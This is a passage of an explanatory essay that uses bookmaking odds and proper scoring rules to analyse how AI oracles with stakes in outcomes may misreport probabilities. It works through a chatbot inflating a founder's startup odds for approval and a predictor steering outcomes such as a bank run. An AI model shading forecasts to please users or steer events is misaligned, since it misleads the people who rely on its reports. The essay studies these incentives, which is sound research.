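# Forecasters with a stake in the outcome: what bookmaking teaches about AI oracles

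## Odds, scoring rules and AI oracles

A probability forecast is the probability someone gives to an uncertain event, such as a 30% chance of rain or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. A forecaster's *belief* is the probability it holds, which readers don't see, and its *report* is the probability it states. The two can differ when the forecaster has a *stake*, which is anything other than its reward for accuracy that makes it better or worse off depending on the event or on how other people respond to the report. Bookmakers are a well-recorded case, since they publish prices on events on which they also stand to win or lose large sums. AI safety researchers have met the same problem. One proposal for using very capable AI safely is to let it only answer questions, which is of little use if the answers are dishonest.

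An extreme example occurred at Ascot racecourse in England on 28 September 1996, when the jockey Frankie Dettori won the first six races. People across the country had backed all his mounts in accumulators, bets that roll the winnings from each race on to the next. After the sixth win, a £1 accumulator was worth £8,365.50 (McGrath, 2006, *The day Dettori's Magnificent Seven left the bookies in tears*), all of it staked on Fujiyama Crest in the next race. Unless a customer had taken the morning odds, the betting shops would pay out at the "starting price", the final odds among the bookmakers at the track. If Fujiyama Crest won, the £1 would become about £109,000 at that morning's odds of 12-1, but about £25,000 at 2-1. The shop chains therefore sent money to the track to bet on the horse and force its price down.

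Fujiyama Crest's price fell to 2-1, which, taken at face value, means a one-in-three chance of winning. Gary Wiltshire, a trackside bookmaker who took the chains' money, said afterwards that he had made the horse a 10-1 shot, or one chance in eleven. The horse won, but that doesn't make 2-1 an honest estimate of its chances. The high-street firms lost roughly £40 million that day, according to Racing Post's *Frankie's Magnificent Seven* (2020).

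Suppose an investment firm asks an AI system how likely a regulator is to approve a merger. The firm holds shares that will jump on approval, and it trained the system with a reward that rises with the firm's profits. The system answers 80%. Either that figure or the 2-1 might be about right. But the stakes gave people a reason to move the price at Ascot, and may have given the AI system a reason to move its answer. A reader who has only the number cannot tell whether that happened, or in which direction.

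### Reading a bookmaker's odds

Decimal odds are the simplest kind to work with. Odds of 3.00 mean that a winning £1 bet returns £3, including the original £1. The British "2-1" describes the same bet by its £2 profit. Whelan (2026), in the university lectures *Basics of Betting Markets*, converts odds to a probability using the bettor's break-even point. Someone who wins a fraction *f* of bets at decimal odds *D* gets back an average of *fD* per pound staked, and so breaks even when *f* equals 1/*D*, the *implied probability*.

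Take a tennis match with odds of 1.80 on one player and 2.00 on the other.

| | Decimal odds | Implied probability | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 1.80 | 0.556 | 52.6% |
| Player B | 2.00 | 0.500 | 47.4% |
| Total | | 1.056 | 100% |

One of the two must win, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The implied probabilities exceed this by 0.056, which is the bookmaker's *margin*, and dividing each of them by 1.056 removes it. Whelan uses the terms differently, calling the total of 1.056 the "overround" and reserving "margin" for the share of stakes that the bookmaker expects to keep, which is 1 − 1/1.056, or 5.3%. The two measures are close when both are small.

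The rescaling assumes that the bookmaker takes the same cut from bets on either player. If it does, 52.6% is its estimate for player A. If it takes a larger cut from bets on A, 52.6% is too high, and the error doesn't show in the arithmetic.

American bookmakers traditionally quote a *point spread* on team sports, a handicap that makes the two sides of the bet about equally likely to win. *Betting with a Point Spread* (Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a basketball game between Orlando and Washington. The odds on who would win were 1.34 and 3.35, which rescale to a probability of about 71% for Orlando. The spread was 7.5 points, so a bet on Orlando paid only if Orlando won by 8 or more, and the odds on both sides were 1.909. With a spread, the bookmaker expresses its opinion through the number of points, and the odds give almost no information about the teams. When the handicap is a whole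 number and the result lands exactly on it, bookmakers refund all bets.

Decimal odds of 1.909 reflect the usual American commission, under which a bettor risks 110 to win 100. A bettor who wins with probability *p* breaks even when 100*p* = 110(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 110/210, or 52.4%. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, uses this break-even rate to judge whether a bettor can profit from a bookmaker's mistakes. Winning slightly more than half the time isn't enough, so a spread can be a little wrong without giving anyone a profitable bet.

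### Exposure, balanced books and shading

A bookmaker's *exposure* is how much its profit or loss depends on which outcome occurs. A *balanced book* is a set of accepted bets with no exposure, so the bookmaker makes the same profit whatever happens. In *The Book Balancing Myth*, Whelan (2026) gives the example of a tennis match where customers have staked €800 on Aryna Sabalenka and €200 on Emma Raducanu. To pay out €950 whoever wins, the bookmaker sets odds of 950/800 = 1.1875 on Sabalenka and 950/200 = 4.75 on Raducanu. It keeps the remaining €50 of the €1,000 staked.

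Books do not stay balanced by themselves. If another €100 arrives on Sabalenka at 1.1875, the bookmaker makes €31.25 if she wins and €150 if she loses. Because it cannot reprice earlier bets, it can only shorten her odds and lengthen Raducanu's for the next customers.

Rescaling the odds in Whelan's balanced book gives Sabalenka an 80% chance, which is her share of the money bet. The bookmaker needed no opinion about tennis to set those odds. If bookmakers worked this way, their odds would reflect what customers believe, or whom they like, and would forecast the result only indirectly. Whelan disagrees with the many popular and academic accounts that say they do work this way.

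*Shading* means quoting odds that differ from the bookmaker's own estimate by more than the ordinary margin. The earlier odds of 1.80 and 2.00 could be shaded or unshaded. With a margin of 0.056 spread evenly, a bookmaker that privately rates the match even would normally quote about 1.89 on each player, but if player A is popular, it might quote 1.80 and 2.00 instead. A second bookmaker that gives A a 52.6% chance would quote 1.80 and 2.00 without any shading. A reader can't tell from the odds alone which bookmaker shaded them. On a point spread, shading is an extra half-point or point, so a team that the bookmaker thinks is three points better is listed as a favourite by three and a half.

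### Paying a forecaster to be honest

Bookmakers earn their money from bets, not from the accuracy of their odds as such. Statisticians in the 1950s instead asked how to pay a forecaster so that it would state its real belief. Their answer was the *proper scoring rule*, a payment rule under which a risk-neutral forecaster (one that cares only about its average payment) does best by reporting its belief, provided it has no stake in the outcome.

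The best-known example is the quadratic score. In the notation of Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, *p* is the forecaster's belief and *q* is its report. The forecaster receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it does not. Its expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²]

= 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The report *q* appears only in the last term, which penalizes any gap between report and belief and is zero when *q* = *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 70% and 0.75 from reporting 90%.

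Most ways of paying a forecaster for being right do not make honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose the forecaster reports a probability *q* and receives *q* if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. Someone who believes 70% then expects 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%. The squared terms in the quadratic score remove this incentive by penalizing overstatement.

The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that its negative is the loss developers use to train language models to predict text. In that narrow task, language models are already trained with a proper scoring rule.

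The guarantee depends on the two conditions in the definition, risk neutrality and the absence of a stake. Armantier and Treich list ordinary situations in which the second condition fails, such as predicting the stock market, a flood or a favourable jury verdict. A homeowner on a river bank who gives odds on a flood has the house at stake as well as the score.

### AI oracles

An *AI oracle* is an AI system that people use to answer questions or give probabilities, and that does not act in the world itself. The entry *Oracle AI* on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a long early treatment that Bostrom co-wrote, judges that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Oracles are appealing because a system that cannot move money, send messages or run machinery has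 few ways to do harm.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that users act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle with goals could pursue them through what it tells people. To address this danger, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, one that answers as if nobody would ever read the answer and one that can choose only from a restricted list. According to the LessWrong entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a deeper objection. He argued that few of the things a system could believe are correct, so a system that reliably finds them must be searching for them. In his view, such a search is already a kind of goal, and more computing power would help achieve it.

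The newest proposal is meant to keep goals from forming. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor trained on a fixed body of data, without the effects of its answers on the world ever feeding back into its training as reward. The paper calls it "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The paper's notion of honesty is also useful to borrow. An honest predictor in this sense can be mistaken, through bad data or too little computing power, but it cannot choose an answer for the sake of the effects that answer would have.

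AI oracles are different from blockchain "oracles", which are services that feed outside facts, such as a share price or a match result, to contracts that run automatically on a blockchain.

### Three kinds of stake

The simplest stake is an *outside payoff*, which depends only on whether the event happens and not on what the forecaster reports. Wiltshire told the Racing Post that the first bet he took on Fujiyama Crest was £40,000 at 4-1. That bet would lose him £160,000 if the horse won, whatever prices he quoted afterwards. The AI system in the merger example is in the same position if its reward rises when the regulator approves and its answer affects neither the decision nor the firm's trades. The shop chains at Ascot fit the category less neatly. They lost only if the horse won, but the amount depended on the starting price, so they spent money to move it.

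An *audience gain* depends on how readers or customers respond to the report. Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (2003) describes New York bookmakers who quoted worse odds on the Yankees to customers they knew were loyal fans. The bookmaker profits from the customer's willingness to take a bad price, and doesn't need the Yankees to lose any particular game. For an AI system, the customer's response is often approval. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and Bengio and colleagues object that this rewards an answer for its effect on the person judging it. If a founder asks such a system about her startup's prospects, "70%" may well earn a better rating than "15%", and she gives that rating years before anyone learns how the startup did.

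*Influence* is the power of a report to change the chance of the event it describes. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle whether her startup will succeed. Her investors also read the answer, so a confident forecast attracts money and effort, and a bleak one drives them away. Heitzig supposes that announcing either 10% or 90% would make that figure the true chance. Both reports would be accurate, so the oracle would determine the startup's chance of success by choosing between them. Heitzig traces the debate over whether public predictions can fulfil or defeat themselves back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928.

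Bookmaking supplies weaker examples of influence, because a bookmaker's odds seldom affect the event. The racehorse Fujiyama Crest did not run faster because its odds were 2-1. Elections are a more plausible case. If donors give more to a candidate because short odds suggest she can win, a bookmaker that shortens her odds slightly improves her chances.

Unlike the other two, influence brings the forecaster no reward by itself. It matters most when combined with an outside payoff, since a forecaster that gains from an event and can make it more likely has an obvious reason to use its report to do so. But an oracle with no interest in the founder, her investors or their money could still have a reason to use its influence, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others, and a system rewarded for predicting well does better when the easy ones happen.

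## How a stake changes a forecaster's best report

A stake can leave a forecaster's report unchanged, or move it towards or away from the outcome the forecaster wants. Comparing the forecaster's expected total, including the stake, across all possible reports shows which of these happens. The examples below use the quadratic score, which gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. As before, *q* is the report and *p* is the belief.

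### Outside payoffs and risk neutrality

Suppose the forecaster also collects a bonus *B* if the event happens. A risk-neutral forecaster then expects its usual average score plus *pB*:

*pB* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The bonus appears only in *pB*, which is the same for every report. Someone who believes 70% and stands to gain 1,000 expects 700.79 from reporting 70% and 700.75 from reporting 90%. The honest report is better by 0.04, the same margin as with no bonus.

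This argument assumes that the report cannot affect the event. When the bonus is large, even a slight effect can make misreporting worthwhile. If reporting 90% instead of 70% raised the event's probability by even 0.0001, the bonus would be worth 0.10 more on average, which outweighs the 0.04 loss from misreporting. In the earlier merger example, an AI system rewarded if the merger is approved has no reason to shade an answer that no one will read, but it may have one if someone at the regulator might read it.

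### Risk aversion

A risk-averse forecaster values an extra pound less when it is already well off. Economists describe this with a utility function *u*, whose slope *u*′ is the value of one more pound and falls as income rises. The forecaster now maximizes expected utility instead of expected income, and setting the derivative to zero gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*u*′(income if the event happens) / *u*′(income if it doesn't)].

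The reported odds are the believed odds multiplied by the value of an extra pound to the forecaster if the event happens, and divided by its value if the event doesn't happen. The report is honest only when those two values are equal.

Even without a bonus, an extra pound usually isn't worth the same to a forecaster whether or not the event happens. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who reports 70% earns £0.91 if the event happens and £0.51 if it doesn't. If it is risk-averse, an extra pound is worth less to it when the event happens, so it lowers its report. With logarithmic utility, where the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 62.4%. Armantier and Treich prove that risk aversion pulls reports towards 50% under every proper rule that pays the same either way at 50%, as the quadratic and logarithmic scores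 do. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, extend the analysis to any number of outcomes and to people who don't maximize expected utility. As a forecaster becomes more risk-averse, its report moves towards the one that pays the same whatever happens. A forecaster that cares only about the worst case makes that report whatever it believes.

A bonus paid if the event happens violates the "no-stakes" condition that the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler stated in 1988, which requires that nothing in the expert's fortune depend on the event except the payment for the forecast. Armantier and Treich show that under any proper scoring rule for a yes/no event, such a bonus *lowers* a risk-averse forecaster's best report.

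Take a belief of 50%, logarithmic utility and a bonus of 1. The condition for the best report becomes

(1 − *q*)/[2 − (1 − *q*)²] = *q*/(1 − *q*²),

which simplifies to 2*q*³ − 3*q*² − 2*q* + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.355, so the forecaster reports 35.5%.

| Report | Income if the event happens | Income if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
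| 35.5% (best) | 1.58 | 0.87 | 1.23 |

The false report works as insurance. By understating the chance of the event it hopes for, the forecaster gets a better score if it loses the bonus, in exchange for a score about 0.02 worse on average. Most people would expect a conflict of interest to push the report up, but a reader who assumed this and lowered the 35.5% further would make the error worse. Participants in Armantier and Treich's experiment reported lower probabilities when a bonus depended on the event. A forecaster that liked risk would overstate the chance instead, because an extra pound would be worth more to it when it was already ahead.

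A bonus can even improve a report. Under the quadratic score, the ratio equals 1 at a belief of (1 − *B*)/2, where the forecaster's total income is the same whether or not the event happens. With a bonus of 0.5, a risk-averse forecaster therefore reports honestly when its belief is 25%. Below that it still overstates, but by less than it would without the bonus. With logarithmic utility, a forecaster who believes 10% reports 21.6% with no bonus and 12.9% with a bonus of 0.5.

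### Why paying more for accuracy may not work

The obvious remedy is to multiply the score until it is much larger than the bonus. With logarithmic utility and a bonus of 1, the best reports are as follows.

| Score multiplied by | Belief 50% | Belief 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 48.1% | 60.8% |
| An unlimited amount | 50.0% | 62.4% |

Larger payments make the bonus matter less, but they also make the score a bigger gamble. However large the payments, the forecaster who believes 70% never reports more than 62.4%, the figure it would report from risk aversion alone. Armantier and Treich show that, without a bonus, the effect of larger payments depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly someone avoids gambling a given fraction of their income. If relative risk aversion stays constant as income rises, as with logarithmic utility, the size of the payments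 doesn't change the report. If it rises with income, larger payments push reports further towards 50%, and participants' reports in their experiment moved towards 50% when the payments rose tenfold.

Tiny payments are a better idea, but only for a forecaster with no stake, because almost everyone is close to risk-neutral over a few pence. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) show more generally that if the no-stakes condition holds, the report approaches the belief as the payments approach zero. This method also fails when the forecaster has a stake. Suppose a forecaster with logarithmic utility has savings of 1 and will gain another 1 if the event happens. However small the score payments are, an extra penny is worth half as much to it if the event happens as if it doesn't. If its belief is 50%, it therefore reports odds of 1 to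 2 instead of even odds, which is a probability of 33.3%.

### When money is worth more in one event than in the other

A homeowner on a river bank believes there is a 10% chance of a flood. A flood would leave her short of cash, so an extra pound would be worth three times as much to her then as in a dry year. Multiplying her believed odds of 1 to 9 by three gives 1 to 3, so her best report is 25% if the score payments are small. She would also pay up to 25p for a ticket worth £1 in a flood, because the same odds apply to small bets.

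Someone who watches her bet, or scores her forecasts, sees only the 25%. Many combinations of belief and need would produce it.

| Belief in a flood | Value of an extra pound after a flood, compared with a dry year | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Three times as much | 25% |
| 25% | The same | 25% |
| 40% | Half as much | 25% |

The homeowner's choices depend on the probability of a flood multiplied by the value she would place on money after one, and small bets on the flood can't separate the two, however many she makes. Kadane and colleagues compare three ways of eliciting an expert's probability: scoring rules, promissory notes and lotteries. The lottery method is the most robust. It asks the expert to choose between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known chance, then adjusts that chance until the expert has no preference. Because there is only one size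 of prize, ordinary risk aversion doesn't affect the result. But the method still requires that the expert have no stake in the event, and the homeowner would value the prize more if it arrived after a flood.

Even a risk-neutral forecaster can have this problem. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) mentions a forecaster whose forecast depends on which of two currencies its score is paid in, because the exchange rate varies with the event. Suppose the event is a devaluation that halves the peso's value, and the forecaster is paid in pesos but spends dollars. If it believes the devaluation has a 50% chance of happening, it does best by reporting 33.3%.

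Access to a betting market distorts the report further. Kadane and colleagues obtain particularly extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium, and a case from Armantier and Treich shows how this can happen. In that case, a forecaster with logarithmic utility earns a quadratic score and also has 0.5 to bet on the event at decimal odds of 2.00. If it believes the event's probability is anywhere between 50% and 70%, its best report is exactly 50%, the market's implied probability, and its belief affects only the size of its bet. At a belief of 60%, for example, it bets half of its 0.5 and reports 50%.

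Chambers and colleagues show that, for two standard families of utility function, an observer who knows the forecaster's utility function can work backwards from the best report to the belief. For example, an observer who knew that a forecaster had logarithmic utility and no stake could infer from a report of 62.4% that the forecaster's belief was 70%. The observer can't do this calculation if the stake is unknown.

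### Audience gains

An audience gain doesn't need risk aversion to distort a report. Let *a* be the weight the forecaster puts on its score, and let *k* be what it would gain from its audience by reporting 100% instead of 0%, in equal steps along the way. It then expects

*a*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²] + *kq*.

Raising the report by a small amount brings in *k* per unit and costs 2*a*(*q* − *p*) per unit. The two balance at

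*q* = *p* + *k*/(2*a*),

unless that exceeds 100%, in which case the best report is 100%.

Suppose the chatbot in the founder example believes her startup has a 15% chance, and that *k* is 0.6 and *a* is 1. The chatbot's best report is 45%, which loses 0.09 in score and gains 0.18 in approval compared with reporting 15%. It would report 60% for a startup it believes has a 30% chance, so the two startups stay in the right order, and a reader who knew *k* and *a* could subtract 30 points from either report to recover the chatbot's belief. But every startup with a believed chance of 70% or more gets a report of 100%, so the reader can't recover the belief in those cases.

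Raising *a* helps. At a weight of 10 the founder hears 18%, and at 100 she hears 15.3%. The error never reaches zero, but a large enough weight makes it as small as the developer wants. But a forecast can be scored only once the answer is known. If the developer can eventually score only one startup question in ten, the effective weight is a tenth of the nominal one. For questions that no one will ever settle, the effective weight is zero, and the forecaster's best report is whatever pleases most.

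The *k*/(2*a*) formula holds only for the quadratic score and a gain that rises steadily with the forecast. Under the logarithmic score, the shift is (*k*/*a*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which shrinks near 0% and 100%, and the founder would hear a forecast of about 27%. The gain can also come all at once, as when a client buys only if the forecast reaches 50%. If the system believes 40%, reporting 50% lowers its expected quadratic score by 0.01*a*. With a sale worth 0.05, it reports 50% if *a* is below 5 and its true belief if *a* is above 5.

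### Influence

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts, a name Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the subject in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. After a forecaster reports a probability *q*, the event has some chance *f*(*q*) of happening. The report is an *honest fixed point* if *q* = *f*(*q*). This condition is weaker than being a self-fulfilling prophecy, since "the sun will rise tomorrow" meets it although no one's forecast makes the sun rise.

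Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether proper scoring rules reward honest fixed points, and found that in general they don't. The quadratic score shows why. Putting *f*(*q*) in place of the belief, the expected score is

1 − *f*(*q*)[1 − *f*(*q*)] − [*q* − *f*(*q*)]².

The last term still penalizes inaccuracy. But the forecaster can now affect the middle term, which is smallest when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The forecaster therefore gives up some accuracy to make the event more predictable.

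Suppose a report of *q* makes the event's chance 0.2 + 0.2*q*, so a report of 100% raises it only to 40%. The honest report is 25%, since 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. But the derivative of the expected score is 0.2 − 1.2*q*, which is zero at *q* = 1/6, so the best-scoring report is 16.7%. With that report, the event happens 23.3% of the time.

| Report | Chance of the event | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
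| 25.0% (honest) | 25.0% | 0.8125 |
| 16.7% (best) | 23.3% | 0.8167 |

The forecaster in this example has a stake in the event only through its score. If it reports 25%, it will earn 0.94 if the event doesn't happen and 0.44 if it does, like a bookmaker who stands to lose 0.5 on the event. A slightly lower report makes that loss a little less likely.

An outside payoff now matters even to a risk-neutral forecaster. With a bonus *B* on the event, the best report becomes (1 + *B*)/6, up to a maximum of 100%. A bonus of 1 raises the report to 33.3%, while the event's true chance is 26.7%. A bonus of 0.5 happens to cancel the exposure created by the score, so the forecaster's report of 25% is honest. With a bonus of 5, the forecaster reports 100%, but the event happens 40% of the time. Increasing the weight on the score only moves the report back toward 16.7%, the best report without a bonus.

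Oesterheld and colleagues give a more alarming example, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Their formula for the readers' response has three honest fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. A run benefits the AI only by improving its score, yet under the quadratic score its best report is 100%, after which a run happens 94.6% of the time.

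### How general the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues show that asking only questions with a single, harmless honest fixed point does not solve the problem in general. For any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which honesty is the only best report when the forecaster has no influence) and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, they construct a world where that is the only fixed point but another report scores higher. They start with a world in which every report makes itself true, so all reports are honest, but some score higher than others. If we then weaken the reports' influence very slightly, only one honest report remains, and the report that scored highest before still beats it, despite now being slightly false.

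Such worlds are not rare. At an honest fixed point, a small change in the report barely reduces accuracy but does change the event's chance. Honesty can be optimal only if this influence is zero at that exact point or the forecaster scores the same whether or not the event happens. The paper proves that, under smooth random choices of *f*, the probability of either condition holding there is zero. The theorem does not cover best reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

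Let *L* be the most that the event's chance can move per unit change in the report *q*. For a yes/no question under the quadratic score, the paper's bounds imply that the gap between the report and the event's chance is at most *L* × |*q* − 1/2|, and so never more than *L*/2. In the worked example, *L* is 0.2 and the gap is 6.7 percentage points, which equals the bound at that report. If *L* is below 1, the report is also within *L*/[2(1 − *L*)] of the honest fixed point.

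For questions with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds and obtained results for 948 of them. The average Euclidean distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10. The location of the fixed point affected the errors more than the strength of the influence did. These are toy worlds with linear responses, and they don't indicate how much influence a real forecaster would have.

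For yes/no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the influence has a known limit. Under this rule, the penalty for misreporting grows exponentially with the probability. In the worked example, such a rule with a growth rate of 20 gives a best report of 26.25% and a true chance of 25.25%, an error of one point. However, a small misreport near 75% is then penalized about 22,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 25%, so an AI trained on this score would have little incentive to learn the lower probabilities accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a tight guarantee has this defect in some form, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If there are several honest fixed points, the exponential rules also make the forecaster prefer the highest or the lowest.

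A strictly proper scoring rule cannot give an honest forecaster the same average score whatever the probability is. In online discussion of these results, one reader wondered about such a score, which would leave the forecaster no reason to prefer a predictable world. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster averages 1 for a certainty and 0.75 for an even chance, and every strictly proper rule has a similar curve. That curve makes honesty the best policy when the forecaster has no influence on the outcome, so flattening it would also remove the reward for honesty.

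### Audits and fixed pay

When the score can't give a forecaster a reason to be honest, an audit might. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds one that is more likely to catch a forecaster the further its report is from the event's original chance. The paper considers two ways a forecast could change that chance. Under "drift", the chance moves towards the forecast, as when a prediction of inflation makes people rush to the shops. Under "reversion", a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when a candidate looks sure to win and supporters stay at home.

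With any strictly proper score and any fine, Chan shows, the original chance is never the best report in either model, unless it is 0%, 50% or 100%. A smooth audit penalty is close to zero for small lies, so a small lie always pays. For drift and the quadratic score he gives the best report exactly. Let α be the strength of the drift, *p* the original chance and (*m*/2)(*q* − *p*)² the expected fine. The best report is

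*p* + α(2*p* − 1)/(*m* + 2 − 4α),

as long as *m* is greater than 4α − 2 and the result lies between 0 and 1. The example with a chance of 0.2 + 0.2*q* is a case of drift, with α = 0.2 and *p* = 0.25. Without a fine, the formula gives 16.7% again. With *m* = 2 the report rises to 21.9%, and with *m* = 10 to 24.1%. Under reversion the errors run the other way, and a forecaster plays down a likely event. Someone who doesn't know how people will respond to a forecast therefore can't tell which way to correct it.

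Chan proposes dropping the score, paying the forecaster a fixed salary and keeping the audit. The forecaster then does best by reporting the original chance, because that minimizes its expected fine. The flat payment in the previous objection gave it no reason to be honest, and the audit supplies one. But the auditor needs some independent idea of the right answer, and Chan admits that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. His standard of honesty is also questionable under reversion. If the original chance of a win is 90%, announcing 90% lowers it to about 64%, so the "honest" report is badly wrong.

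### What the results assume about an AI

Each result needs the AI to want something in particular.

| Result | Attitude to risk | What the AI values | Influence on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside payoff leaves the report honest | Neutral | Its score plus the payoff | None |
| A bonus on the event lowers the report | Averse | Its score and the bonus, pooled as one income | None |
| An audience gain adds *k*/(2*a*) | Neutral | Its score plus the audience's response | None |
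| The best report is not an honest fixed point | Neutral | Its score alone | Some, which the AI takes into account |

The results on event-dependent utility require only that a unit of reward be worth more to the AI in one outcome than in the other.

Developers usually train AI systems to maximize average reward, so a system that valued only its reward would be risk-neutral. It would have no insurance motive, and outside payoffs would matter only through influence. But if a developer sets the reward to the system's forecasting score plus the firm's profits, up to a cap, extra score is worth nothing once profits reach the cap. The system then behaves in some ways like a risk-averse forecaster with a bonus. Training also doesn't guarantee that a system will value its reward at all, and none of these formulas predicts the reports of a system that wants something else.

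The results on influence also assume that the AI chooses its report by looking ahead to the effects. Oesterheld and colleagues model an expert who knows how the world will respond and picks the report with the highest expected score. They contrast this with procedures that treat the event's chance as given. In one such procedure, each new report matches the chance that the previous report produced. Starting from 50% in the worked example, the reports run 30%, 26%, 25.2% and so on, and settle at the honest 25%. In the bank-run example, the same procedure settles at 10% from any starting point below 60%, and at 90% from any starting point above it. Both reports are accurate, and the AI isn't steering towards either, but the bank's survival depends on where the procedure starts.

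## Why a bookmaker's best price differs from its best estimate

A bookmaker needs a good estimate, since one that badly underrates a likely winner will lose a lot of money. But the most profitable price usually isn't the estimate plus an even margin. Economists have offered four explanations: customers favour one side, the bookmaker already stands to lose too much on one result, some customers know more than the bookmaker, or the bookmaker faces little competition. Any of these could explain a given set of odds, but each implies different causes for a change in those odds.

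### Customers who favour one side

Levitt's model of American football betting uses three quantities. The share of the money on the favourite is *f*, the chance that the favourite covers the spread (wins by more than its handicap) is *p*, and the commission on losing bets is *v*, normally 0.1. The bookmaker collects 1 + *v* on each unit that loses and pays 1 on each unit that wins. On average, the share of the money that loses is *f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *f*)*p*, or *f* + *p* − 2*pf*, so the expected profit per unit bet is

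(2 + *v*)(*f* + *p* − 2*pf*) − 1.

If *p* is one half, the terms in *f* cancel and the profit is *v*/2, or 5%, however lopsided the betting. If *f* is one half, the terms in *p* cancel and the profit is again *v*/2. A bookmaker can therefore earn its commission either by predicting games well or by predicting customers well. If it can do both, it can earn more. The formula is the same as

*v*/2 + 2(2 + *v*)(*f* − ½)(½ − *p*),

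and the second term is positive when the favourite attracts more than half of the money but covers the spread less than half of the time.

| Share of money on the favourite | Chance the favourite covers | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 5.0% |
| 63% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 63% | 48% | 6.1% |
| 37% | 48% | 3.9% |

The bookmaker controls *p* through the spread, since an extra half-point makes the favourite cover a little less often. In the third row, moving *p* by two percentage points raises profit by more than a fifth. The same change loses money in the last row, where customers prefer the underdog.

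Shading also leads some customers to bet on the other team. Suppose 65% of the money backs the favourite at an accurate spread, and this share falls by one point for each point the bookmaker lowers *p*. The formula then gives the highest profit, 7.4%, when *p* is 42.5%. But underdogs would then cover 57.5% of the time, and a bettor needs to win only 52.4% of bets to make money, so anyone who noticed could profit by backing every underdog. To avoid attracting these bettors, the bookmaker has to stop lowering *p* at about 47.6%, where it earns 6.3%. Levitt calls the customers' preference a bias but doesn't insist it is a mistake, since people may simply enjoy backing favourites.

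Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, derive the customers' response from their beliefs. Those beliefs are spread evenly over some range, and each gambler bets in proportion to the gap between their own probability and the price. The bookmaker knows the true probability and has no competitors. It sells tickets that pay £1 if the event happens and tickets that pay £1 if it doesn't, and the two prices define an interval of probabilities. Gamblers whose beliefs fall inside the interval don't bet. The most profitable interval is a third as wide as the range of beliefs, and its centre is

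⅔ × the true probability + ⅓ × the gamblers' average belief.

Suppose the true probability is 50% and the gamblers' beliefs run from 41% to 71%, with an average of 56%. The bookmaker's best interval runs from 47% to 57%, centred on 52%. The bookmaker charges 57p for a ticket on the event and 53p for a ticket against it. A reader who rescales these prices to add up to 100% gets a probability of 51.8% for the event.

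In the same model, a bookmaker who honestly centres the interval on the true probability of 50%, with the best width for that centre, earns about 95% as much as one who shades it. A bookmaker who uses the best interval centred on the gamblers' 56% earns only 68% as much as the one who shades. In this example, knowing the true probability is worth much more to the bookmaker than being free to shade it.

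Honest pricing costs the bookmaker little here because it has a margin. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, consider a bookmaker without one, whose prices on two outcomes add up to £1. It can expect a profit only if its price lies strictly between its own belief and the customers' average belief. If those are again 50% and 56%, the best price is about 53p, and the bookmaker can expect no profit at an honest price of 50p. Zhu and colleagues conclude that maximizing profit and eliciting information are incompatible goals.

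If customers' preferences explain shading, odds should move towards whatever the customers believe. A bookmaker that can tell its customers apart should quote them different odds, as Strumpf's New York bookmakers did with Yankees fans. The amount the bookmaker already stands to lose on the game should not affect the odds.

### Bets already taken

Lorig, Zhou and Zou (2019), in *Optimal Bookmaking*, model a bookmaker that can change its prices continuously as bets arrive. Each bet pays £1 if it wins, so the price *u* is also the implied probability. In one version, bets on an outcome with probability *p* arrive at a rate proportional to (1 − *u*)/*u*, and the bookmaker expects to earn *u* − *p* on each. Its expected profit per minute is then proportional to

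(1 − *u*)(*u* − *p*)/*u* = 1 + *p* − *u* − *p*/*u*,

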